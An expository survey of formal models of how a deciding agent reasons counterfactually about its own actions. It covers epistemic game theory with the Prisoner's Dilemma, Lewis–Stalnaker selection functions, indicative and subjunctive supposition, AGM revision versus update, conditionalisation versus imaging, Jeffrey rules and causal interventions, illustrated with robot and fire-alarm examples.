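# Formal models of agents that reason about their own actions: belief, preference and counterfactual supposition

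## What a model of a choosing agent contains

An agent that chooses between actions has to compare them, but it will perform only one. So an agent that is about to do A has to answer a question of the form "I am going to do A; what would happen if I did B?" Decision theorists, game theorists and logicians have built formal models of how an agent might answer it, and computer scientists meet the same question when they design programs that reason about their own behaviour. The economist Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann as saying that a decision-maker must consider "what would happen if one did something different from what one actually does". An agent that has settled on A believes it will not do B, so it has to reason from a premise it takes to be false, and there is more than one sensible way to do that.

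### Actions and payoffs

A model starts from the actions open to each agent and the agent's preferences over the outcomes. In a game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) uses the British game show *Golden Balls* to show why the preferences matter. Two contestants each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If one steals and the other splits, the stealer gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about her own money should steal, since stealing never earns her less and sometimes earns her more. But if she prefers an even split to taking everything, and would rather the other player got the prize than nobody did, she gets an outcome she likes better by splitting, whatever the other player does.

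Payoffs are numbers that represent an agent's ranking of outcomes, taking into account everything the agent cares about. Only the order of the numbers matters if the agent's beliefs are all-or-nothing. The differences between them also matter when the agent weighs outcomes by their probability.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who can each inform on the other. Each player cooperates (C) or defects (D) without seeing what the other does. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

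| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In either column, Player 1 gets more by defecting, 3 rather than 2 if Player 2 cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if Player 2 defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1, which is less than the 2 each would get if both cooperated. The argument for defection compares payoffs within a column, so it holds Player 2's choice fixed while varying Player 1's. Much of the disagreement is about whether Player 1 has to reason this way.

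### States and beliefs

An epistemic model adds the players' beliefs, which the payoff table leaves out. It consists of a set of states and specifies, for each state, the action each player takes and the states each player considers possible. B₁(ω) denotes the states that Player 1 considers possible at ω. A proposition is the set of states in which it is true, so "Player 1 defects" is the set of states where her action is D. She believes a proposition at ω if it is true in every state in B₁(ω). If belief comes in degrees, a probability for each state replaces the set B₁(ω).

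States are finer than the cells of the payoff table, because two states can agree on what everyone does but differ in what someone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls this feature crucial for analysing rationality. Beliefs can also be false, since ω need not belong to B₁(ω). One of Bonanno's examples can be read as two people trying to meet at one of two cafés, with payoffs of (2, 3) if both go to the first, (3, 2) if both go to the second and (0, 0) otherwise. In one state of the model, Player 1 goes to the first café, believing that Player 2 is going there, while Player 2 goes to the second, believing that Player 1 is going there, so both get 0.

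These models usually also assume that an agent is never uncertain about its own action. If Player 1 cooperates at ω, she cooperates in every state in B₁(ω). This assumption fits the period after the agents have decided but before they learn what the others did. Bonanno therefore reads "player i chooses x" as "player i has irrevocably made up her mind to play x".

A very small model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, also his, has two states. It leaves out Player 2's beliefs for brevity.

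| State | Player 1 does | Player 2 does | States Player 1 considers possible | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | C | C | α only | 2 |
| β | D | D | β only | 1 |

### What the bare model leaves out

Bonanno starts from what he calls the basic definition of rationality, that a choice is rational if it is optimal given the decision-maker's preferences and beliefs. This means that choosing *a* is rational if there is no other available action *b* that the agent believes would lead to an outcome it prefers to the one it expects from *a*.

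The basic definition of rationality is permissive. In 2011 followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping, who had predicted the Rapture for 21 May, gave up their jobs and sold their homes to spread the word. By the basic definition they acted rationally, given that they believed him and presumably wanted to be taken up. Calling them irrational requires a further principle by which to criticize the belief itself. The same is true of a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cooperates because she believes that Player 2 will do whatever she does.

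At α, Player 1 cooperates, believes that Player 2 cooperates and expects 2. To apply the definition and tell whether cooperating is optimal, we need to know what she believes she would get by defecting. But α is the only state she considers possible, and she cooperates in it. Because she is certain of her own action, she cannot consider possible any state in which she defects. She does defect in β, but the model doesn't connect β with what she believes at α about defecting.

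Player 1's payoffs, her action and her beliefs about what is actually going on do not settle whether cooperating is rational. We can see this by adding a third state, γ, in which Player 1 defects and Player 2 cooperates, so that her payoff is 3, and leaving her beliefs at α unchanged. If β is the state that would result if she defected, she compares 2 from cooperating with 1 from defecting, and cooperating is rational. If γ is that state, she compares 2 with 3, and cooperating is not rational.

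Game theorists nonetheless routinely judge rationality in bare models. The usual formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, evaluates each of an agent's actions using the probabilities the agent assigns to the others' actions. In one of its examples, Ann plays "up" and thinks Bob is equally likely to play "left" or "right". With "up" she gets 3 if he plays left and nothing otherwise, and with "down" she gets 1 if he plays right and nothing otherwise. Her expected payoff is 3/2 for "up" and 1/2 for "down", so "up" is rational. The figure for "down" uses the beliefs Ann has while playing "up". That may well be right, but it assumes that Bob's behaviour would be no different if she played "down". The economist Hyun Song Shin remarked of such cases, in a line Bonanno quotes, that "the assumptions are buried implicitly in the discussion". In the three-state Prisoner's Dilemma,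 using the formula amounts to picking γ.

### Selection functions and closeness

A modeller can make the assumption explicit by adding a selection function, which gives, for any state and any proposition, the closest state or states in which the proposition is true. The idea comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). On their theory, "if E were the case, F would be the case" is true at a state ω when F is true in all the states closest to ω in which E is true. The set of selected states, written f(ω, E), always lies inside E. If E is already true at ω, modellers usually require f to pick out ω itself, since supposing something already true should change nothing. Stalnaker held that there is always exactly one closest state, while Lewis allowed ties.

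In the three-state model, f(α, "Player 1 defects") can be {β}, {γ} or, if Lewis is right that states can tie for closest, {β, γ}. In the last case, defecting might give Player 1 a payoff of 1 or 3, and ranking the outcomes is no longer enough to compare defecting with cooperating. If she gives the two states equal probability, and the payoffs measure strength of preference, she expects 2 from defecting, the same as from cooperating.

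In the original two-state model, β is the only state in which Player 1 defects, so any selection function that returns a state must return β, and cooperation comes out rational. Leaving γ out of the model therefore guarantees this result.

The theory specifies how a selection function works but not which states count as close. Bonanno illustrates the difficulty with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his friends, many of them level-headed and afraid of heights, went mad at the same moment. The two count different states as close because the father assumes that the bridge is as usual and the friends have changed, while the son assumes that his friends are as sensible as usual and something has happened to the bridge.

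Lewis at first proposed that closeness was overall similarity as people ordinarily judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. In Fine's example, Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and he never presses it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war, so overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. The first is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, the second is to match the actual world perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

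This deals with the Nixon case, since the short circuit would need a small miracle of its own, but it has trouble with a more ordinary one. Someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin then comes up heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds plainly true, but it is true only if the result of the toss stays the same. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. They matter here because an agent in a game often faces the same question. It imagines acting differently and asks whether something outside it, such as the coin toss or the other player's choice, would have been the same.

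A modeller also cannot keep everything else equal when supposing that an agent acts differently. Player 1 is on her way to the first café, where she expects to find Player 2. In the closest state in which she goes to the second café, if she still believes that Player 2 is at the first, she is going where she expects to find nobody, so she is no longer rational given her own beliefs and preferences. If she is still rational in that state, her belief about Player 2 must be different.

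### What would happen and what the agent believes would happen

The selection function described so far could represent either the world or the agent's view of it, and whether we judge the agent rational depends on which we use. In Bonanno's example, Ann wants hot water and faces two taps, marked "hot" and "cold". The labels are reversed, but she doesn't know this. If she turned the tap marked "cold", she would in fact get hot water. She believes the opposite, so she turns the tap marked "hot" and gets cold water, and nobody would call her irrational.

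The basic definition therefore requires counterfactual beliefs, the agent's beliefs about what would be the case if it acted differently. Bonanno describes two ways to represent them. One gives each agent its own selection function, which describes how its beliefs would change under each supposition. The other uses a single selection function for the facts, applies it in every state the agent considers possible, and pools the results. Ann, for example, considers possible only states in which the labels are correct. Of the states in which she turns the tap marked "cold", the closest to these are ones in which cold water comes out, so she believes it would. Bonanno finds no relevant difference between the two constructions for games in which everyone moves once and simultaneously. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) gives a probabilistic version, in which each player has, for every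 strategy he might switch to, a probability distribution over what would happen if he did.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best action given a player's beliefs can differ from the action that is in fact best. Suppose that Player 2 is a computer that receives Player 1's choice as input and copies it. Player 1 would in fact get 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. But if she believes that Player 2 will defect, and would still defect if she cooperated, then she expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is therefore rational for her, although she would get one more point by cooperating.

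### Two ways of supposing

To suppose something is to accept it provisionally, for the sake of argument, and work out what to think given it. English has two forms for this, and a well-worn pair of sentences shows that they can come apart:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept the first sentence. The second is false, as far as anybody knows, because Oswald acted alone. The first expresses an indicative supposition, in which one supposes that something is in fact so, much as if one had just learned it, and keeps the rest of one's evidence, including that Kennedy was shot. The second expresses a subjunctive supposition, in which one supposes that something were made so and keeps only the facts it would not affect, which do not include Kennedy's death. Philosophers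 usually credit the pair to Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out that in his own example the subjunctive sentence is the acceptable one. It is reasonable to say that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today, but not that if Oswald didn't shoot him, Kennedy is alive today.

Grammar is only a rough guide to which supposition a speaker has in mind. If the FBI had narrowed the suspects to Oswald and Jones before arresting Oswald, the director might explain why she had also brought Jones in by saying "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, despite its subjunctive form, this sentence has a true reading, on which it reports where the evidence pointed.

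It is not obvious whether deliberation calls for indicative or subjunctive supposition. Someone still deciding when to leave the office might ordinarily say, "If I leave the office at 4 pm I will not be stuck in ..." According to the philosopher Keith DeRose, with whom Bonanno agrees, saying "If I were to leave at 4 pm I would not be stuck in traffic" suggests that the speaker is more or less ruling the option out. On this view, the indicative is suited to making a decision and the subjunctive to checking one already made. Many decision theorists, however, use the subjunctive for both.

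The indicative conditional poses a problem for an agent certain of its own action. Frank Ramsey gave the classic description of this conditional in a remark published in 1931 and reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. He wrote that two people who argue about "if p, then q" add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue on that basis about q. Ramsey had in mind people who are in doubt about p. If one of them is certain that p is false, he wrote, the question means nothing to that person except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Player 1 at α is in this position because she is certain that she does not defect.

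The payoff Player 1 expects from defecting can depend on whether she supposes it indicatively or subjunctively. For example, she may believe that Player 2 thinks much as she does. If she supposes indicatively that she is defecting, she may treat this as a sign that he is defecting too, and expect a payoff of 1. If she supposes subjunctively that she were to defect, she may believe that he would still cooperate, and expect 3.

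### The decisions that remain

After writing down the states, beliefs and payoffs, a modeller still has to decide which supposition the agent makes, what formal rule changes its beliefs under that supposition, and what stays fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the analysis depends heavily on whether the modeller assumes causal independence, meaning that one player's choice would not alter the other's. The agent also needs a rule for choosing an action based on the imagined results, especially when a supposition leaves several results possible.

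A model does not even have to assume that the agent is certain of its own action. Bonanno prefers to model the beliefs a player has before choosing, which include no prediction of what the player will choose. Such an agent does not yet believe that it will do A, so when it considers doing B, it is not supposing anything it believes to be false.

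## Choosing how the agent supposes something

Once a modeller has decided whether an agent supposes something indicatively or subjunctively, the model needs a rule that maps the agent's present beliefs to its beliefs under the supposition. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) arranges the four standard rules in a table.

| | All-or-nothing belief | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
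| **Indicative supposition** | Revision | Conditionalisation |
| **Subjunctive supposition** | Update | Imaging |

Revision changes a set of beliefs to fit new information about an unchanged situation. The standard theory of revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published its postulates in 1985. Update changes a set of beliefs to fit a change in the situation. Its standard postulates come from Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon (1992), who studied how a computer's store of information should change when the world does. More recently, Eva and colleagues have argued that these postulates also govern subjunctive supposition.

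Conditionalisation sets the probability of every state that conflicts with the supposition to zero and rescales the rest. If c(X) is the agent's probability for X, then its probability for X on supposing S is

c(X | S) = c(X and S) / c(S), provided that c(S) is greater than 0.

Imaging, which David Lewis introduced in 1976, uses a selection function. A state in which S is true keeps its probability, and a state in which S is false passes its probability to the closest state in which S is true. For any state ω in which S is true, the new probability is

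cₛ(ω) = c(ω) + the sum of c(ω′) over every state ω′ in which S is false and f(ω′, S) = ω.

States in which S is false end up with probability 0. This formula assumes there is always a single closest state. Generalised imaging allows ties and divides the probability among the tied states.

### The book and the magazine

A robot knows that a room contains a book and a magazine, one on the floor and the other on the table. It doesn't know which is where, so it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The example goes back to a 1986 paper by Matthew Ginsberg, and Eva and colleagues tell it about a woman called Philippa looking into a badly lit room.

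The robot may come to believe that the book is on the floor by seeing it there, or by putting it there without looking at what was on the floor before. Conditionalisation fits the first case and imaging fits the second.

| What is on the floor | Probability at first | After conditionalising on "the book is on the floor" | After imaging on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the magazine | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
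| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot sees the book on the floor, it can rule out the state in which only the magazine is there, so the probability that the magazine is on the floor falls to 0. If the robot instead puts the book there, the magazine stays where it was. The 0.5 probability of "only the magazine" therefore moves to "both", and the probability that the magazine is on the floor remains 0.5.

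Revision and update give these same results without numbers. The robot initially considers two states possible: only the book is on the floor, or only the magazine is. Revision by "the book is on the floor" keeps only the first state, so the robot believes that the magazine is on the table. Update changes each state separately to make the sentence true. The first state stays as it is, and the second becomes one where both are on the floor, so the robot has no belief about where the magazine is.

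The subjunctive answers depend on a state to which the robot gave probability 0. If the modeller had listed only the two states the robot considers possible, imaging would have moved all the probability to "only the book", and the magazine's probability would have fallen to 0, as it does under conditionalisation. The Prisoner's Dilemma model without γ has the same defect.

### Where revision and update part

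Revision and update have a good deal in common. Under both, the agent accepts what it supposes, accepts the logical consequences of whatever it accepts, and treats logically equivalent suppositions alike. Eva and colleagues trace the main difference to two postulates:

- **Preservation** (AGM): if S is consistent with everything the agent believes, the agent keeps all its beliefs on supposing S.
- **Compositionality** (Katsuno and Mendelzon): the result of supposing S is what one gets by taking each state the agent considers possible, supposing S there, and pooling the results.

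The robot believes that exactly one item is on the floor, and the supposition that the book is on the floor is consistent with that belief. By Preservation, the robot must keep the belief, so it concludes that the magazine is on the table. By Compositionality, it must also apply the supposition to the possibility that only the magazine is on the floor. This introduces the possibility that both items are on the floor, so the robot must give up the belief that exactly one is.

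Revision and update both change as little as possible, but revision minimises the change to the agent's beliefs as a whole, while update minimises the change to each state separately. Lewis drew the same contrast between conditionalisation and imaging. Imaging, he wrote, involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds". Conditionalisation can move probability to dissimilar worlds, but it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the states consistent with the supposition. In the table above, "only the book" and "both" start with probabilities 0.5 and 0. Conditionalisation keeps "both" at 0, while imaging makes the two equal.

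Revision and update also differ when an agent's beliefs are already inconsistent. Revision by any consistent proposition restores consistency, but update cannot, because it works by changing each state the agent considers possible, and an agent with inconsistent beliefs considers no state possible.

### What a belief threshold does

People often say that conditionalisation is the probabilistic version of revision and imaging the probabilistic version of update. To test this, Eva and colleagues use a threshold t, greater than 1/2 and at most 1, to turn probabilities into all-or-nothing beliefs. The agent believes whatever has a probability of at least t. Under a supposition, it accepts whatever has a probability of at least t after conditionalising or imaging. They then check which postulates the accepted propositions satisfy.

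A probability threshold for belief does not alone guarantee that an agent's beliefs are consistent. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one will win. Many of the results therefore assume what the paper calls Cogency, which requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them.

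Given Cogency, conditionalisation satisfies all the AGM postulates if the threshold is at most about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. It also satisfies them if the threshold is 1. In between, Preservation can fail. Suppose a robot with a threshold of 0.8 is unsure whether a warning light is on and whether a corridor is clear:

| | Corridor clear | Corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Light on** | 0.30 | 0.15 |
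| **Light off** | 0.55 | 0 |

The robot believes that the corridor is clear, which has a probability of 0.85. This belief is consistent with the light being on. But if the robot supposes that the light is on, the probability that the corridor is clear drops to 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67, and the robot no longer accepts that it is clear.

Lowering the threshold doesn't make these probabilities acceptable, because they then violate Cogency. At a threshold of 0.6, the robot would believe that the corridor is clear (0.85) and that either the light is off or the corridor is blocked (0.70). Together these entail that the light is off, which has a probability of only 0.55, so the robot would fail to believe something its beliefs entail.

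Imaging satisfies all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates at any threshold, given a stronger form of Cogency that also covers counterfactual conditionals. This form requires, for instance, that an agent believe X if it believes S and believes that X would be true if S were.

Eva and colleagues find no such conditions under which conditionalisation fits update or imaging fits revision. The book and magazine example shows why imaging violates Preservation. Imaging lowers the probability of "exactly one item is on the floor" from 1 to 0.5, which is below every permitted threshold.

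Conditionalisation violates Compositionality because it depends on small probabilities that the agent's all-or-nothing beliefs do not reflect. For example, two agents with a belief threshold of 0.8 might both give probability 0.9 to the state in which neither X nor Y is true. One gives nearly all of the remaining 0.1 to the state in which only X is true, and the other gives it to the state in which only Y is true. They have the same beliefs, so Compositionality requires them to accept the same things on supposing "X or Y". But after conditionalising on "X or Y", the first accepts X and the second accepts Y.

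The usual analogy therefore holds, but for indicative supposition it holds only under restrictive conditions. Few people would say they believe something they think only 62% likely, and a threshold of 1 allows belief only in what is certain. A modeller can fairly safely simplify by switching between beliefs and probabilities, but the choice between indicative and subjunctive supposition changes the answer.

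### Suppositions with probability zero

An agent certain of its own action cannot use ordinary conditionalisation to consider the alternatives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma model, Player 1 at α gives probability 0 to defecting, so conditionalising on defection would mean dividing 0 by 0. Imaging avoids this by moving the whole probability of α to the closest state in which she defects. Revision also gives an answer, but Preservation does not constrain it, because the supposition contradicts what she believes. The answer depends on how the modeller has ranked the states she doesn't consider possible.

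One remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, uses functions that give P(X | A) a value even when A has probability 0, subject to the rule

P(B and C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

His example is a fair coin that someone flips until it lands heads. The probability that it never lands heads is 0, but one can still suppose that it never does and reason from there.

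Arló Costa also argues that AGM is the wrong model of indicative supposition. AGM requires a consistent result for every consistent supposition. Someone who believes that Oswald alone killed Kennedy can coherently suppose indicatively that Oswald didn't. But "If nobody killed Kennedy, Johnson didn't become president" sounds absurd, and Arló Costa thinks one cannot coherently suppose indicatively that nobody killed Kennedy. He concludes that probability 1 covers two attitudes, expectation and full certainty. The person merely expects that Oswald was the killer, and so can suppose otherwise, but is fully certain that somebody killed Kennedy. If he is right, an agent that has made up its mind can suppose indicatively that it acts differently only if it expects its choice without being fully certain of it.

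### Supposing something to a degree

An agent can decide to do something without being sure that it will succeed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed to model such an agent as supposing only to some degree that it performs the action. In a partial supposition of this kind, the agent provisionally raises its probability for S to some value x below 1 and works out what else to change. If the supposition is indicative, the usual rule is Jeffrey conditionalisation:

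c\*(X) = x · c(X | S) + (1 − x) · c(X | not-S).

Replacing conditionalisation with imaging in both places gives a rule called Jeffrey imaging:

c\*(X) = x · cₛ(X) + (1 − x) · c₋ₛ(X),

where c₋ₛ is the result of imaging on not-S. Suppose the robot raises its probability that the book is on the floor from 0.5 to 0.8. Under Jeffrey conditionalisation, the probability that the magazine is on the floor falls to 0.2. Under Jeffrey imaging it stays at 0.5, which is what one would want if the robot is thinking about moving the book.

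However, Jeffrey imaging has an odd side effect. When the robot supposes that the book is more likely to be on the floor, it becomes less confident that anything is on the floor. It was initially certain that at least one item was. To image on "the book is not on the floor", it has to move the probability of "only the book" to "neither", so under that supposition at least one item is on the floor with probability 0.5. The formula then gives a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 that at least one item is on the floor, down from 1.

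Eva and Hartmann (2021), in *The Logic of Partial Supposition*, object that Jeffrey imaging can violate a monotonicity condition they propose. The condition is that if p entails q, partially supposing p should never lower the probability of q. Deciding to play football, for example, should not make it less likely that one plays football or basketball. Jeffrey conditionalisation always satisfies the condition, but Jeffrey imaging can fail to, whether the probability goes to a single closest state or is divided among several, either in fixed proportions or in proportion to their earlier probabilities. In one of their examples, raising the probability of a state from 0.3 to 0.35 lowers the probability of a proposition it entails from 0.6 to 0.5775.

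A later result strengthens the objection. In a more general framework for partial supposition, accounts based on imaging always violate monotonicity, and Jeffrey conditionalisation is the only account that satisfies it. Anyone who accepts both the framework and monotonicity cannot distinguish indicative from subjunctive partial suppositions.

Zhang (2024), in *On the dilemma for partial subjunctive supposition*, partially defends Jeffrey imaging and argues that the conflict is instead between two properties, conservativeness and convexity. A conservative rule changes nothing when the agent supposes something to the degree it already believes it. A convex rule gives a weighted average of what the agent would think on fully supposing S and on fully supposing not-S. Jeffrey imaging is convex but not conservative. If the robot supposes to degree 0.5 that the book is on the floor, which it already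 believes to that degree, its confidence that at least one item is on the floor falls from 1 to 0.75. If it supposes this to degree 0.8 instead, that confidence is 0.9. So a higher degree of supposition does raise the probability of what S entails, compared with supposing S to its present degree.

Jeffrey conditionalisation is the only rule with both properties. If a rule has both, the agent's present probabilities must be the weighted average of the two full suppositions. Only the full supposition of S contributes to that average in the states where S is true, so it must give those states their present probabilities divided by c(S), as conditionalisation does.

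The robot's case suggests giving up convexity. Jeffrey imaging treats the remaining 0.2 as the probability that something takes the book off the floor, but when a robot's attempt to move a book fails, things usually stay as they were. Mixing cₛ with the robot's original probabilities c represents this better. If the attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing, the book is on the floor with probability 0.8, the magazine stays at 0.5, and the robot remains certain that at least one item is there. Such a mixture cannot lower the probability of anything S entails, since cₛ gives every such proposition probability 1, but it only works for suppositions that raise the probability of S.

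### Causal models and intervention

Imaging depends on which states count as close, which the formula doesn't specify but a causal model can. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete state. An intervention, an operation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, deletes the arrows into a variable and sets its value. The variable's effects respond as before, but its causes do not change.

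In the robot's case, whoever last tidied the room decided whether the book or the magazine went on the table, so that decision is a common cause of both items' positions. If the robot intervenes on the book's position, it cuts the arrow from the decision to the book but keeps the arrow from the decision to the magazine. The probability that the magazine is on the table therefore stays at 0.5.

Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, use causal models to account for full and partial suppositions, both indicative and subjunctive. In their example, a fire in Alice's office has a probability of 0.005. A fire would cause heat and set off an alarm with probability 0.98. Without a fire, the alarm goes off with probability 0.15. Alice's colleague Bob would hear the alarm, and it would cause the building to be evacuated. For a full indicative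 supposition that the alarm goes off, Alice conditionalises on the alarm going off. For a full subjunctive supposition, she intervenes on the alarm. For a partial subjunctive supposition, she deletes the arrow from fire to alarm and raises the alarm's probability to the chosen value, here 0.8.

| | At first | Full indicative | Full subjunctive | Partial indicative | Partial subjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
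| Fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Heat | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| Alarm | 0.154 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bob hears it | 0.155 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Evacuation | 0.160 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.786 | 0.786 |

The two kinds of supposition agree about the alarm's effects and disagree about fire and heat, as they should.

Gebharter and colleagues do not discuss monotonicity, but the causal rule violates it too, as a calculation with their numbers shows. "The alarm goes off" entails "the alarm goes off or there is no fire", which is false only if there is a fire and no alarm. The probability of a fire and no alarm is initially 0.005 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. The partial subjunctive supposition raises it to 0.005 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000, so the probability of the entailed proposition falls from 0.9999 to 0.999. This violation is unsurprising, because the rule amounts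 to a weighted average of an intervention that turns the alarm on and one that keeps it off. Like Jeffrey imaging, it is convex without being conservative.

One could reply that monotonicity is at fault. If the alarm no longer responds to fires, a fire without an alarm is more likely, and Alice should be less confident that there is either an alarm or no fire. I think this is a fair description of an alarm with a broken sensor. But Alice was only meant to raise the probability of the alarm, and the rule also removed the alarm's ability to detect fires.

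The account also uses "imaging" more broadly than Lewis did. Gebharter and colleagues write full subjunctive supposition as a form of generalised imaging in which every state, including those where the alarm already goes off, passes on its probability in the same proportions. Lewis's rule leaves the states where the supposition is true alone and moves the probability of the rest to states that resemble them. The generalised version gives the right totals, but a transfer that kept the alarm states fixed, and moved the probability of each other state to alarm states with the same facts about fire and heat, would give the same table. Gebharter and colleagues allow that other transfers might work. The causal model determines what stays fixed, since generalised imaging without causal restrictions can, as they point out, turn any set of probabilities into any other.

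### What a wrong choice looks like

If the robot conditionalises on "the book is on the floor" after putting it there, it becomes certain that the magazine is on the table. But its action gave it no information about the magazine, so if someone then asks it to fetch the magazine, it will go to the wrong place half the time. The robot has treated a fact it brought about as evidence of how things already were. Alice would make the same mistake if she considered testing the alarm and conditionalised on its going off, which would raise her probability of a fire from 0.005 to 0.032.

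The opposite mistake is to respond to an observation by imaging, which wastes evidence. A robot that does this after seeing the book on the floor still gives a probability of 0.5 to the magazine being on the table, although it has seen enough to know that the magazine is there.

Update can go wrong even when the agent is actually changing something. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) describes a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it, when the cup may be broken. Standard update requires the whole instruction to succeed from every state the robot considers possible, so it may select a state in which a broken cup is full. An alternative drops the states from which the instruction cannot succeed, but then the robot concludes that the cup is intact merely because it was told to fill the cup. Aravanis and Koutras instead weaken the instruction separately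 in each state, so that where the cup is broken, the robot moves it without filling it.

Sometimes a more careful description of the supposition removes the difference between the rules. Eva and colleagues cite an argument by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern that one can redescribe a changing world as a static one by attaching times to the facts. The robot could then conditionalise on "I moved the book to the floor at noon" instead of "the book is on the floor". If its decision to move the book was independent of where the magazine was, the magazine's probability stays at 0.5.

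This doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma if Player 1 takes her own choice as evidence of Player 2's. "I defect" already describes her act, so conditionalising on it and intervening on her choice still give different answers. Evidential decision theorists say she should decide by conditionalising, and causal decision theorists say she should decide by intervening.

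## Deciding what stays fixed when the agent imagines acting differently

Suppose Player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that Player 2 will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Steven Brams and Lawrence Davis, among others, defended this kind of reasoning in the 1970s by appealing to the symmetry of the game. Others imagine that the players are identical twins, or similar in some other way that guarantees they make the same choice. Game theorists call this the identicality assumption. Her choice is rational by the basic definition, so the dispute is about her beliefs.

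Bonanno represents her beliefs by giving her a selection function in the two-state model.

| State | Player 1 does | Player 2 does | States Player 1 considers possible | On supposing that she cooperates | On supposing that she defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | C | C | α only | α | β |
| β | D | D | β only | α | β |

At α she believes that both players cooperate. When she supposes that she defects, she selects β, where Player 2 defects too. This satisfies AGM's coherence requirements on revision, because they don't restrict what Player 2 does in the selected state. She can also coherently believe in the three-state model that Player 2 would defect if she did, by treating β as closer to α than γ is.

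With probabilities, we can work out how strong the connection has to be. Let p be the probability she gives to Player 2 cooperating on the supposition that she cooperates, and q the probability she gives to it on the supposition that she defects. Then she expects

- from cooperating: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- from defecting: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q.

Cooperating is optimal if p − q is at least 1/2. The player we started with has p = 1 and q = 0, but cooperating would also be optimal with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2.

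### The independence condition

The usual objection is that the players choose without seeing each other's choices, so her switch to defection could not make Player 2 switch. Bonanno quotes the philosopher William Harper (1988), who wrote that "a causal independence assumption is part of the idealization built into the normal form", where the normal form is the payoff table. Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), also holds that a different choice by one player could not have influenced the other's.

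Bonanno turns the objection into a condition on beliefs, which he states in two forms. In the belief-revision form, whatever action she supposes herself to take, she must consider possible exactly the actions by Player 2 that she considers possible now. In symbols, for every action x,

{σ₂(ω′) : ω′ in f₁(ω, x)} = {σ₂(ω′) : ω′ in B₁(ω)},

where σ₂(ω′) is what Player 2 does in ω′, and f₁(ω, x) contains the states she considers possible on supposing that she does x. Our player violates this at α. She considers only cooperation by Player 2 possible, but on supposing that she defects, she considers only defection possible.

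The causal form uses a selection function f to represent what would in fact happen if Player 1 acted differently. It requires that, in every state ω′ she considers possible, Player 2 would do what he does in ω′ whichever action x she took, so σ₂(ω″) = σ₂(ω′) for every ω″ in f(ω′, x). The condition covers only the states she considers possible because her rationality depends on her beliefs about causes.

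The causal form implies the belief-revision form if her beliefs under a supposition combine the results from each state she considers possible. The converse fails, and the difference matters when beliefs are probabilistic. Suppose she cooperates, gives probability 0.9 to Player 2 cooperating, and thinks that if she defected he would do the opposite of whatever he is doing. She considers both of his actions possible under either supposition, so she satisfies the belief-revision form. But p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. A modeller who uses probabilities should therefore require that the probabilities of Player 2's actions, and not only the set of possible actions, stay the same under both suppositions.

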